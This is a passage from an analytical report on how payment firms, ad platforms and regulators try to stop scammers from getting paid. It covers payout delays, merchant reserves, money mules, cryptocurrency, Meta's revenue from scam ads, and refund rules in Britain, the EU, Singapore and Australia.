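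Royalty payments in the music business are delayed mainly for accounting reasons. CD Baby explains that each service has to add up the plays, calculate what it owes and send a report, which the distributor then processes. This delay deters fraud only if someone uses the time to look for it and then withholds the money. A longer delay would not have stopped Michael Smith, whose royalties continued after his distributor had flagged his plays.

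The effect of Google's terms also depends on timing. Google can deduct a publisher's earnings, and it can withhold payment as soon as it starts investigating the publisher. An investigation that starts on July 15 can therefore stop the payment for June's earnings, but one that starts on July 30 is usually too late.

### Merchant reserves

Acquiring banks delay paying part of the money they owe to risky merchants. McCoy and colleagues found in 2012 that providers of high-risk accounts commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. The period is long because cardholders can dispute a payment many months later. After a complaint of criminal conduct, the merchant may lose all the money held back.

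A reserve protects the bank, but it can also deter a merchant with thin margins. If a pharmacy program sells $1 million of pills a month, its reserve levels off at $300,000 to $600,000. Savage estimated net revenue at 10% to 20% of gross, so losing the reserve would wipe out one and a half to six months of profit.

A reserve does much less to deter a fake shop that ships nothing. Suppose the shop takes $100,000 in a month, spends $40,000 on advertisements and then disappears. If the bank holds back 10% of its income, the shop loses $10,000 and still makes a profit of $50,000, before any chargebacks that the bank manages to deduct in time. The bank would have to hold back more than 60% to turn the operation into a loss. Holding all of a new shop's income for two months would give many customers time to notice that nothing had arrived, but an honest shop needs that income to buy stock.

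### Holding a victim's transfer

Platforms delay everyone's pay and then look for fraud, whereas a bank delays a transfer because it already suspects a scam and needs time to speak to its customer.

British banks used to have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to add 72 hours if they suspect fraud, according to Lessar and Baxter (2024), writing for the law firm DLA Piper. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how banks should use this power, which is optional:

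1. The bank needs reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect that someone other than its customer is acting dishonestly. An unusual payment justifies asking questions but doesn't justify a delay by itself.
2. It tells the customer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs.
3. It uses the time to talk to the customer or to others, such as the police. It may also try to talk the customer out of paying.
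4. Within four business days of receiving the order, it makes the payment or refuses it. The delay doesn't give the bank any new grounds for refusing.
5. If the delay causes the customer to owe interest or a late fee, the bank pays it. It doesn't have to compensate for a missed investment.

Some firms asked the regulator to confirm that they could try to persuade customers, because a customer who trusts the scammer may pay through another bank if refused. The main difference from Edelman's model, in which the payer only has to find out the truth, is that the victim also has to believe it.

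How well a payment delay works probably depends on the type of scam. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims pay within an hour, while a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. A parent who has just heard a cloned voice asking for bail money can phone the real child within minutes, so a four-day delay is more than enough. Someone who has watched invented profits grow on a fake trading platform for two months may still believe in them after four days, particularly if the scammer has warned that the bank will try to interfere.

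Delays can protect victims without deterring scammers. Suppose each victim of an investment scam tries to send £10,000, and finding and persuading a victim costs the scammer £500. Banks would have to stop 95% of the payments to make the scam unprofitable. If they delay half of the payments and persuade half of those customers to cancel, a quarter of the victims keep their money, but the scam is still profitable.

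No one has published a good measurement of what the British power to delay payments achieves. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, looked at authorized push payment scams, in which the victim is tricked into making the transfer. After October 2024, the monthly value of these scams on Britain's main instant-transfer system was about 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million less a year. But banks also had to start reimbursing most victims that month, and Frontier mainly credits this duty for the drop. The government introduced the power to delay payments to support the reimbursement duty, so the two effects are hard to separate.

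Even the size of the fall is uncertain. The trade body UK Finance reported that losses to these scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Seers, a Reuters reporter. UK Finance counts claims when banks close them, so its 2025 figure includes many investment scams from before the change. Frontier counts scams when they happen, which is better for judging a new rule, but it collected its data in December 2025, before many victims of slow scams had realized they were being scammed. It also thinks some fraud may have moved to payments that the reimbursement rules don't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

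During the consultation on the guidance, some respondents wanted banks to report their delays for each banking channel. Such reports would be useful if they also showed how many customers canceled a delayed payment, how many went ahead, and how many of those later reported a scam.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police overrule the victim. They can order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, for up to 30 days at a time. The power is meant for people nobody has managed to persuade that they are being scammed. A British bank's delay is least effective for these people. The police's estimate of the losses they prevented in 2025 doesn't show how much these orders contributed.

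A US bill introduced by Representative Young Kim would let banks hold suspicious checks and wire transfers for longer, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026).

The receiving bank can sometimes delay payment too. Under the British guidance, it isn't liable for paying out late if it had to hold the money to comply with financial crime law. This is closer to Edelman's idea, since the suspected money mule is the one who waits and the bank doesn't have to persuade the victim of anything.

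## How do deceivers get around payment controls?

Deceivers usually get around identity and merchant checks by paying someone else to pass them. They rent a stranger's bank account, buy an ad account that a platform has already approved, or apply for card payments in the name of a shell company. These workarounds raise K, the cost of an account that can receive money, but the money still has to pass through the same bank or platform. Cryptocurrency avoids more of the controls because it removes the acquiring bank from the payment, though victims still have to buy the coins somewhere and scammers have to sell them. Operators who lose their advertising income can keep their audience and sell it something instead.

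| Way around | Control it defeats | Effect on the chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Bought or rented platform accounts | Advertiser and payee verification, bans | Stays, K rises |
| Forged documents and faces | Identity checks at sign-up | Stays, K rises less if forgery is cheap |
| Money mules | Name checks, banks' checks on account holders | Stays, K rises |
| Shell merchants | Card networks' merchant rules | Stays, K rises |
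| Gift cards and payment apps | Merchant rules, chargebacks | Moves to the card issuer or the app |
| Cryptocurrency | Chargebacks, bank recalls | Partly disappears |
| A new business model | Demonetization, payout delays, clawback | Moves to whoever handles the new income |

### Accounts that someone else opened

The code that a platform texts to a new user's phone is the cheapest check to defeat. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive the code for customers. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what these sellers charge. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, who worked on the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial," according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies,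 say researchers* (2025).

The researchers also tried the service. Fake US Facebook accounts passed the check 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both charged 26 cents an attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second.

Japan's price is about 19 times the American one, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. But a Facebook account registered in Russia can reach people anywhere, so one country's strict phone rules do little to protect its own users. The rules matter more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the country code.

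Accounts that have passed stricter checks cost more. In August 2026 the security company DomainTools surveyed websites that sell accounts (*SecuritySnack*, 2026). One charged $9 for a new account on X and $20 for an old one, since platforms are less suspicious of old accounts. Another asked between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts held through an agency, which Google trusts more. Others advertised bank accounts and verified accounts with payment companies. The survey covers what the sites claim to sell, and some probably cheat their customers.

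A YouTube channel already approved to earn advertising income should be worth much more than one that isn't, because the buyer skips months of building an audience. Some of the sites sell YouTube accounts, but DomainTools lists none that advertise approved channels, so the price is hard to establish. Suppose such a channel earns $500 a month and a buyer expects to run it for six months before YouTube notices. It would be worth up to $3,000 to him. If YouTube reviewed the channel whenever the payee changed and caught him after one month, it would be worth at most $500. Honest creators would seldom face this review, because they rarely change who gets paid.

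DomainTools recommends similar checks for ordinary accounts. It says platforms should look for accounts that sit idle for months and then suddenly place many ads, and for old accounts whose device, country and recovery email all change at once. The second pattern often means someone has hijacked a legitimate account, so asking for new proof of identity also protects the owner.

### Forged documents and faces

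Many banks and platforms let people open accounts remotely. The applicant sends a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video, and software checks that the faces match. Generative AI can help fake both. The FBI says scammers use it to make identification documents, according to FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

There is little evidence of how often this works. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) draws on the database that British banks and other firms use to share fraud cases. The database recorded nearly 130,000 identity frauds in the first half of 2026, up 9%, and 68% of them targeted bank accounts or payment cards. Cifas describes growing concern about AI impersonation and altered documents, but its totals don't separate AI forgeries from conventional use of stolen details or show how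 many forgeries got through. AI has probably lowered K here, but by an unknown amount.

Data on money mules suggest that forgery is not the main way to get an account at a traditional bank. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the British think tank RUSI, used anonymized data on known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank, which also funded the work. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old, so the holders had mostly opened them long before criminals used them. The pattern may differ at newer, app-based firms, where several interviewed experts thought sign-up checks were weaker.

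The best defense against a forged document is to check it against its source, for example by reading the signed chip in a passport instead of judging a picture of the passport. That would make AI-generated documents much less useful, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening an account with their own passport and face and then handing the account over to a deceiver.

### Money mules

The Australian Federal Police says criminals pay mules A$200 to A$500 for the use of a bank account, and often a commission of about 10% of the money that passes through. Cifas recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, and 57% involved people under 30. Some mules don't know what they are doing, or are victims themselves.

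The British total was 69% higher than a year earlier, but much of that rise may reflect firms starting to use a new category for mules, which Cifas introduced in 2025. Cifas reports over 22,000 cases for the whole of that year. If the counts are comparable, there were about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025 and 14,300 in the second, so the number has since fallen slightly.

Britain's National Crime Agency estimates that mule accounts move about £10 billion of stolen money a year, according to Which?'s *5 signs your loved one is a money mule*.

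Besides defeating name checks, mules move money quickly. In the Lloyds data on £7.2 million leaving mule accounts in the summer of 2024, nearly 28% of the money received was gone within 15 minutes and another 25% within an hour. Less than 15% was left after a day, so a victim who realizes the next morning that the voice on the phone was cloned is usually too late to save the money.

Much of the money still passes through a few receiving firms, so better controls there would affect a large share of it. Instant bank transfers carried 57% of the money out of the Lloyds mule accounts, and one firm received a fifth of that money. Across Britain, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups handled about 8% of instant payments in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. With better controls, some of the money would probably leave by other routes. Debit cards already carried 18% of the money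 out of the Lloyds accounts and cash withdrawals 10%, and experts expect card use to grow as banks watch transfers more closely.

A freeze can work if someone reports the fraud quickly. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Those cases accounted for less than 6% of the losses reported to the FBI that year, and they were probably among the easiest to stop, because the FBI depends on prompt reports.

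One freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 an elderly homebuyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a criminal posing as a title company. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner, who had also been tricked, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The bank already knew about the account and questioned the transfer, so the city's bank was able to recall the money.

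Sharing such information between banks makes it harder to use a mule twice. *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reviews how firms use the Cifas database and a mule-detection tool. A mule whose name is in the database may be refused elsewhere, so the recruiter has to find someone new. At A$200 to A$500 a person, replacing mules is only a nuisance for a large operation.

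### Why the same price deters some and not others

The Australian prices show whom a higher K affects. The table assumes a fee of A$350, the middle of the range, and a 10% commission.

| Money the account receives | Fee | Commission | Share that goes to the mule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 | A$350 | A$100 | 45% |
| A$10,000 | A$350 | A$1,000 | 14% |
| A$100,000 | A$350 | A$10,000 | 10% |

A scammer who collects A$1,000 before the bank closes the account pays about 40% of it to the money mule. If tighter checks doubled the mule's fee, the scammer would lose 80% and might give up. The same increase would cost a group that collects A$100,000 less than half a percent of its income.

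A higher K therefore removes a larger share of operators than of revenue. Suppose 1,000 operators each earn between nothing and $2,000 from an account before losing it, spread evenly, and have no other costs. If an account costs $500, a quarter of them can't make a profit. At $1,500, three-quarters can't, but the 250 who remain were earning 44% of the original revenue. Removing the other 750 still matters for the kinds of deception that AI has opened to beginners, such as fake shops and content farms.

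Organized groups also reduce K for everyone else, because a small operator who could never recruit his own mules can rent some from a group that has hundreds. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, finds that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to others. Koroleva (2026) reports in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* that criminal groups in Southeast Asia that once kept to one trade now share financial infrastructure, and that scams cost the wider region as much as $114.1 billion in 2025.

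But closing a marketplace that many criminals depend on forces them all to look for new suppliers at once, although they may soon find them. Experts estimated that Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian online marketplace for fraud tools and money laundering, had handled more than $24 billion in about four years, according to OCCRP's *Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High* (2025).

### Shell merchants

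Deceivers use shell companies to take card payments, much as they use mules to receive bank transfers. Recorded Future describes scam merchant accounts as "costly to acquire," without giving a price, which is why operators work hard to hide them. Sellers now advertise ready-made accounts with Stripe, a payment processor, and Shopify, which hosts online shops. Another service offers to keep Stripe accounts from being banned, much as payment processors for counterfeiters used to screen out test buyers.

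Recorded Future recommends that issuing banks group all their customers who have paid a suspect merchant and check what share later reported fraud. If the share is well above normal, the bank blocks the merchant and considers replacing the cards. This works even if the bank never finds the scam website, so a shell company with a clean record doesn't protect the scammer. But a small bank may have only one or two customers among the victims, and would need other banks' data to see a pattern.

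### Gift cards and payment apps

Scammers have been moving from gift cards to payment apps. Reports of fraud through payment apps rose from 65,320 in 2023 to 90,571 in 2024, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that the use of gift and reloadable cards in impostor scams fell sharply between 2020 and 2024. Companies can still cancel the unspent balance on a gift card or freeze a recipient's payment app account, as PayPal did with the sellers of online attacks.

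Scammers do not seem to have changed methods mainly to escape card rules. The Kansas City Fed calculated the average reported loss in 2024 by payment method:

| How the victim paid | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Bank transfer | $44,000 |
| Cryptocurrency | $30,000 |
| Check, cash or money transfer | $14,000 |
| Payment app | $4,000 |
| Credit, debit or gift card | $3,000 |

Few people can put $44,000 on a card, so investment scammers would ask for a bank transfer whatever Visa and Mastercard did. In 2025 Americans reported losing $736.9 million through credit cards and payment apps, and over $4 billion through bank transfers or cryptocurrency, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. Stricter merchant rules protect shoppers, but they can't prevent most of the reported losses.

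### Does cryptocurrency make payment controls useless?

The case for this is strong in investment fraud. In 2025, complaints involving cryptocurrency, which has no chargebacks, accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54%, of the losses reported to the FBI. Among AI-related losses, the share was at least 74%, and 83% by another of the FBI's totals.

Cryptocurrency is a weak way around payment controls for shopping scams. In the Kansas City Fed's data, it appeared in 40% of reports of investment scams in 2024, and between 2020 and 2024 its share of losses rose in every major type of scam except online shopping. This evidence is indirect, but it fits what happened to online pharmacies and sellers of attacks, who lost most of their card or PayPal customers when they asked for unfamiliar payments. Shoppers become suspicious of a shop that accepts only cryptocurrency, but victims of a fake trading platform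 expect to buy it.

Most victims also start with ordinary money, and whoever converts it to cryptocurrency can intervene. Some victims use cryptocurrency kiosks, which accept cash. Victims reported losing $389 million through kiosks in 2025, up 58%, and people aged 60 or over lost two-thirds of it. Kiosk operators can impose a daily limit or delay a new customer's first purchase, and the Kansas City Fed suggests that governments regulate kiosks for this reason. Limits would do less to protect someone who buys from an exchange over several weeks and may sincerely tell the exchange that the purchase is an investment.

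The scammer then has to turn the coins into money he can spend. Many scammers prefer stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a dollar. The companies that issue the main ones can freeze the tokens at any address. In June 2025, for example, the US Department of Justice asked a court to let it keep about $225 million in stablecoins traced to investment scams. But the freeze has to come before the scammer swaps the tokens for bitcoin, which nobody can freeze. Victims of slow scams often don't report them for months.

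Exchanges that check their customers' identities can also block the sale. But some sites in the DomainTools survey offer exchange accounts too, so a scammer may be able to sell through an account in someone else's name. An exchange's identity check then has the same weakness as a bank's, and getting past it costs another K.

The FBI has had some success contacting victims before they send more money. In 2025, agents in its Operation Level Up told 3,780 people that they were caught in a cryptocurrency investment scam, and 78% of them had not known. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. That is only 3% of the $7.2 billion that victims of such scams reported losing that year, and the estimate depends on guessing how much they would have gone on to send. Still, the operation shows that cryptocurrency payments can be traced to victims in time to prevent further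 losses.

Cryptocurrency makes chargebacks useless and greatly reduces the chance of getting money back. Controls are still possible at the banks, kiosks and exchanges on either side of the coin transfer, but they have to work before the money moves.

### Selling something else

An operator who loses advertising income can earn from the same audience in other ways. For example, a channel that gets 2 million views a month at $2 per thousand earns $4,000. If YouTube stops paying, the operator can replace the $4,000 by selling a $100 course to 40 people, or one buyer per 50,000 views. He also avoids the payout delay and the clawback, because neither applies to money that viewers pay him directly.

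Courses can bring in far more than this. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses IM Mastery Academy of taking more than $1 billion from people around the world through an investment training and business scheme. The agency has also sued companies that exaggerated how much customers could earn with their AI products. None of these cases involves a channel that had lost its advertising, but they show how much money a dishonest seller can make from an audience.

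Other operators send viewers to someone else's scam for a fee. Recorded Future found advertising offers that paid for sending Black Friday visitors to credit card "sweepstakes," which it considers almost certainly part of fake-shop scams. These operators don't need a merchant account, only a way to collect the commission. Payment controls on them therefore depend on the affiliate network that pays the commission, which could verify its payees and delay their money as an ad network does.

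Selling fake views and comments is a poor substitute for the $4,000. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which about €10 bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. At that price, a seller would need around 400 orders a month to make as much, while competing with large suppliers.

Demonetization still reduces the income of operators who have these options. An operator who could sell courses, for example, was probably already selling them alongside the ads. Switching from ads to other income is most worrying when it turns a careless operator into a dishonest one. Ads on a channel of fake animal rescues cost each advertiser a fraction of a cent per view, but a fake charity appeal on the same channel could cost a viewer $50. A platform that stops paying such a channel but leaves it online should at least watch which links it adds next. If the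 channel sells through a shop, buyers who feel cheated can dispute the payment, and the channel is subject to the card networks' rules.

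## Do the companies that handle the money have reason to act?

Some do, because the law makes them pay when they fail to stop a scam. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most victims of transfer scams, and the banks with the worst fraud records have since improved the most. Advertising platforms keep what scammers pay them and generally owe the victims nothing. Their reasons to act, such as keeping users and honest advertisers, are weaker. Staff at Meta worked out that scam ads brought in far more money than the company expected to pay in fines.

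### Who earns and who loses

An ad platform collects its money before anyone has been cheated. Which? reported that in one month, rogue advertisers spent more than £21,000 with Meta on over 250 ads that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, to promote an investment scam. They presumably expected to take more than that from victims, and Meta would owe none of it back. An acquiring bank is worse off because it has to cover chargebacks if a fake shop vanishes.

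A simple rule describes the platform's choice. Suppose an advertiser brings in revenue m, and the platform would lose c, in refunds, fines and departing users, if the advertiser turned out to be a fraud. If the chance of fraud is p, banning the advertiser pays only when

p > m/c

Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, a November 2025 investigation based on internal documents. If a company bans an advertiser when its expected loss from fraud exceeds its earnings, a 95% threshold would make sense only if it loses about 5% more from a fraudulent advertiser than it earns from him. Meta also had to consider the cost of banning honest businesses by mistake. But even if each mistake cost it an extra ten times what it earns from an advertiser, the threshold would imply that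 a fraudulent advertiser cost it only about 1.6 times what it earned from him.

The next table shows what would happen if platforms had to refund victims, assuming that victims lose $3 for every $1 a scammer spends on ads (an invented figure) and that the platform has no other losses.

| Share of victims' losses the platform refunds | Chance of fraud above which a ban pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
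| 35% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 33% |

When Meta suspected an advertiser of fraud but did not ban it, Meta charged it more to win ad auctions, which the company called a "penalty bid." If a 30% surcharge drove away 20% of suspect ads, revenue from those ads would still rise 4%, so a platform could profit from the penalty. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue, which suggests that Meta didn't profit from it. A surcharge makes sense for an advertiser who is 40% likely to be a fraud, since a ban would probably hit an honest business, but it is hard to defend for one who is 90% likely to be a fraud.

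Meta gave big advertisers more chances than small ones. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. The rule above predicts this, because a larger m raises the threshold unless c rises with it.

### What Meta's staff calculated

In internal documents from late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but would not give it. He said the documents gave a selective view of Meta's work and user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. A separate, narrower estimate put revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion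 a year.

| Item in Meta's documents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ads for scams and banned goods, 2024 projection | $16 billion a year |
| Ads with clear signs of fraud | $7 billion a year |
| Fines Meta expected for scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser | About $2 billion |
| Revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion on 2024 revenue |
| Cost of possible rules in Europe and Britain making Meta liable for scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

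A $1 billion fine would equal about seven weeks of the $7 billion in annual revenue. According to a November 2024 document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. The same document states that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

The $7 billion overstates what Meta gains from these ads, because it could sell much of the space to someone else. If three advertisers bid $10, $9 and $8, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid, removing a scammer who bid $10 reduces Meta's income from $9 to $8. Similarly, unverified advertisers supplied about 45% of Meta's revenue in 2024, but its staff estimated that blocking them would cost at most 4.8% of revenue, presumably because most would verify themselves and other advertisers would buy the remaining space.

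Meta could have verified advertisers in any country within six weeks, according to Carrier Management. Its staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, then postponed and later canceled the announcement. The documents contain no reason for the cancellation, though they do record worries about cost. A company that works with Google had quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Stone said Meta turned down the quote because the company's process took too long. Managers also feared that free checks would undercut a verified-business badge that Meta sells for up to $349.99 a month. After Reuters published these findings, Meta promised to get 90% of its revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026.

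Meta also limited how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could give up. In the first half of 2025 the limit was 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. He may be right, since Meta removed four campaigns in 2025 that had been paying it $67 million a month. Unless other advertisers replaced most of that money, those removals alone would have reached the limit in about two months.

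### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

The clearest evidence that Meta could have done more comes from its business in China, which brought in over $18 billion in 2024. In the second half of that year, a special team cut banned ads' share of Meta's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%, according to Reuters' December 2025 investigation, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Based on 2024 revenue, that 10-point drop is worth about $1.8 billion a year.

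Meta then told the team to pause after what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck," meaning Mark Zuckerberg, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 banned ads were back at about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. Neither statement explains why the share of banned ads rose again.

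Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of roughly 10% and so have reason to accept scammers. Ads from these agencies could stay up while a person reviewed them, even after Meta's software had flagged them. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, most of it through accounts with this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the monthly total. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

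In early 2025, Meta had already started paying agencies less if they brought in too many bad ads. In principle this is better than a surcharge on the advertiser, because an agency with honest clients stands to lose future commissions. But it works only if the reduction exceeds what the agency earns from dishonest clients, and the accounts that staff found in May suggest it changed little.

### Why Meta obeyed Taiwan

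Fines worked in Taiwan because the total would have grown with every ad. Meta verified its advertisers there after its staff calculated that the threatened fines of $180,000 per unverified scam ad would exceed its total profit in the market. A total of 1,900 fines would have cancelled out a year's income from the Taiwanese ads that broke its rules, and the government detected many times that number of scam ads in the worst week of 2024. Meta has paid little in practice, so the threat of fines was far more important than the payments.

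The threat was credible partly because Taiwan is a small market, so regulators could threaten penalties larger than what Meta earned there. But Meta could also have left without much damage to its business. A small country that demands too much risks losing the service and whatever honest advertisers get from it.

### The European Commission's findings

The European Union can threaten more. In the preliminary findings mentioned earlier, which it published on December 3, 2026, the Commission concluded that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive ads had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission made these main criticisms:

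- Meta did not properly assess the risk, including ads in which AI-generated versions of public figures claim to have profited from an investment.
- It did not detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically.
- It did not give users adequate tools for reporting scam ads.
- It did not learn from experience, although its first four annual risk reports all identified the problem.

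The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers better and exchange scam warnings with banks. A bank could then learn that a customer's "broker" advertises with deepfakes, and Meta could learn which ads had led to reported losses.

Meta "firmly" rejected the Commission's findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). These totals can't resolve the dispute because they don't show how many scam ads remained. Meta can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision.

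The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be more than $12 billion, which is more than the $7 billion a year it makes worldwide from high-risk scam ads. But the Commission's fines so far have been much smaller. PPC Land lists €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026. A fine the size of Temu's would equal about 12 days of Meta's revenue from those ads.

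The process is also slow. The Commission opened its case in April 2024, and at the rate in Meta's documents, such ads have earned the company around $18 billion worldwide since then. The Commission's fine would punish Meta for assessing and managing the risk badly, so unlike Taiwan's, it would not automatically rise with each scam ad.

### Making British banks pay

Britain took a different approach and made banks refund the victims. The rule, in force since October 7, 2024, covers people, very small businesses and charities tricked into sending a bank transfer within the country. It works as follows:

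1. The victim reports the scam to the bank that sent the money.
2. That bank refunds the victim, normally within five business days, up to £85,000. It may deduct up to £100.
3. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.
4. The sending bank can refuse if the customer was not careful enough, for example by ignoring a specific warning. It can't refuse on this ground, or deduct the £100, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

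The third step was the biggest change because, before October 2024, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it had opened the money mule's account. Many large banks already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members returned 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms returned 17%.

The value of these scams fell by about 21%, and the pattern across firms suggests that the rule helped. Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the worst records for receiving scam money reduced it, relative to their total transfers, by 52% to 94%, while the five with the best records reduced it by at most 23%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to have more normal figures the next. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their transfers,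 as the best, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The share is higher for scams the rule covers. Banks refunded 88% of the money lost to these scams, or £316 million, from the start of the scheme to March 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The £72.6 million refunded in the first three months of 2026 was the highest quarterly amount so far. That may reflect slow scams that victims had only just recognized, or fraud may be rising again.

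Frontier estimated that the rule costs payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year, compared with the £73 million annual fall in fraud. The net benefit is doubtful if the rule pushed scams into transfers abroad, which it doesn't cover. Losses on those scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, even after allowing for scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier still thinks the rule was worth having, because fraud would probably have grown without it, partly due to AI.

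The rule puts no cost on the companies where scams begin. About 69% of cases, and 30% of losses, start on online platforms. A bank may therefore have to refund someone who lost money through an ad that Meta was paid to show. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator wants technology and telecom companies to do more and plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use. Publishing the data will probably achieve little on its own. The regulator published banks' fraud records from 2023, and Frontier found no evidence that this directly changed what the banks did.

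### Which companies other places hold liable

The EU is due to hold a final vote on December 14, 2026, on new payment rules that include a narrower refund requirement. Its member governments approved the rules 27 to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), and a European Parliament committee backed them on December 1. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), banks would have to refund customers within 15 business days, subject to conditions, when a fraudster had posed as their bank. The requirement would not cover a parent who pays after hearing a clone of their child's voice, or someone who trusted a deepfake investment ad.

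The deal that EU negotiators reached in November 2025 also lets a bank that has refunded a victim claim the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Financial advertisers would have to show the largest platforms that they are authorized, much as Google already requires in Britain.

If a platform is liable for fraud only after being warned about it, people must be able to warn it. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. A similar record would become expensive if each ignored report could lead to a claim from a bank. But a platform with poor reporting tools would receive fewer reports and so face fewer claims, which makes the Commission's criticism of Meta's tools more important.

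Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes companies pay only if they neglect specific duties. It covers phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing login details and then takes the money. If the bank neglected one of its duties, such as sending real-time alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company failed to filter scam text messages, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, which account for most of Singapore's scam cases.

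Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million, and lets victims seek compensation from a company that broke its duties. The duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it. The government chose banks, telecom companies and digital platforms as the first industries, so the law is planned to cover the businesses that Britain left out.

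| Place | Who pays the victim | Condition for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving banks, half each | The victim made a covered transfer and was not too careless |
| EU, if Parliament approves | The victim's bank, which may claim from a platform | The fraudster posed as the bank |
| Singapore | The bank or the telecom company | The company failed a listed duty in a phishing case |
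| Australia | A bank, telecom company or platform | The company broke its duties |

Britain's rule gives companies more reason to invent new defenses than Singapore's does. If a new check cost £3 per risky payment and avoided an average of £5 in refunds, a British bank would buy it. A Singaporean bank that had already done everything on the government's list would save nothing until the check was added to that list. Singapore's approach makes costs easier to predict, which matters to a small firm that one large claim could hurt badly.

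### Do refunds make people careless?

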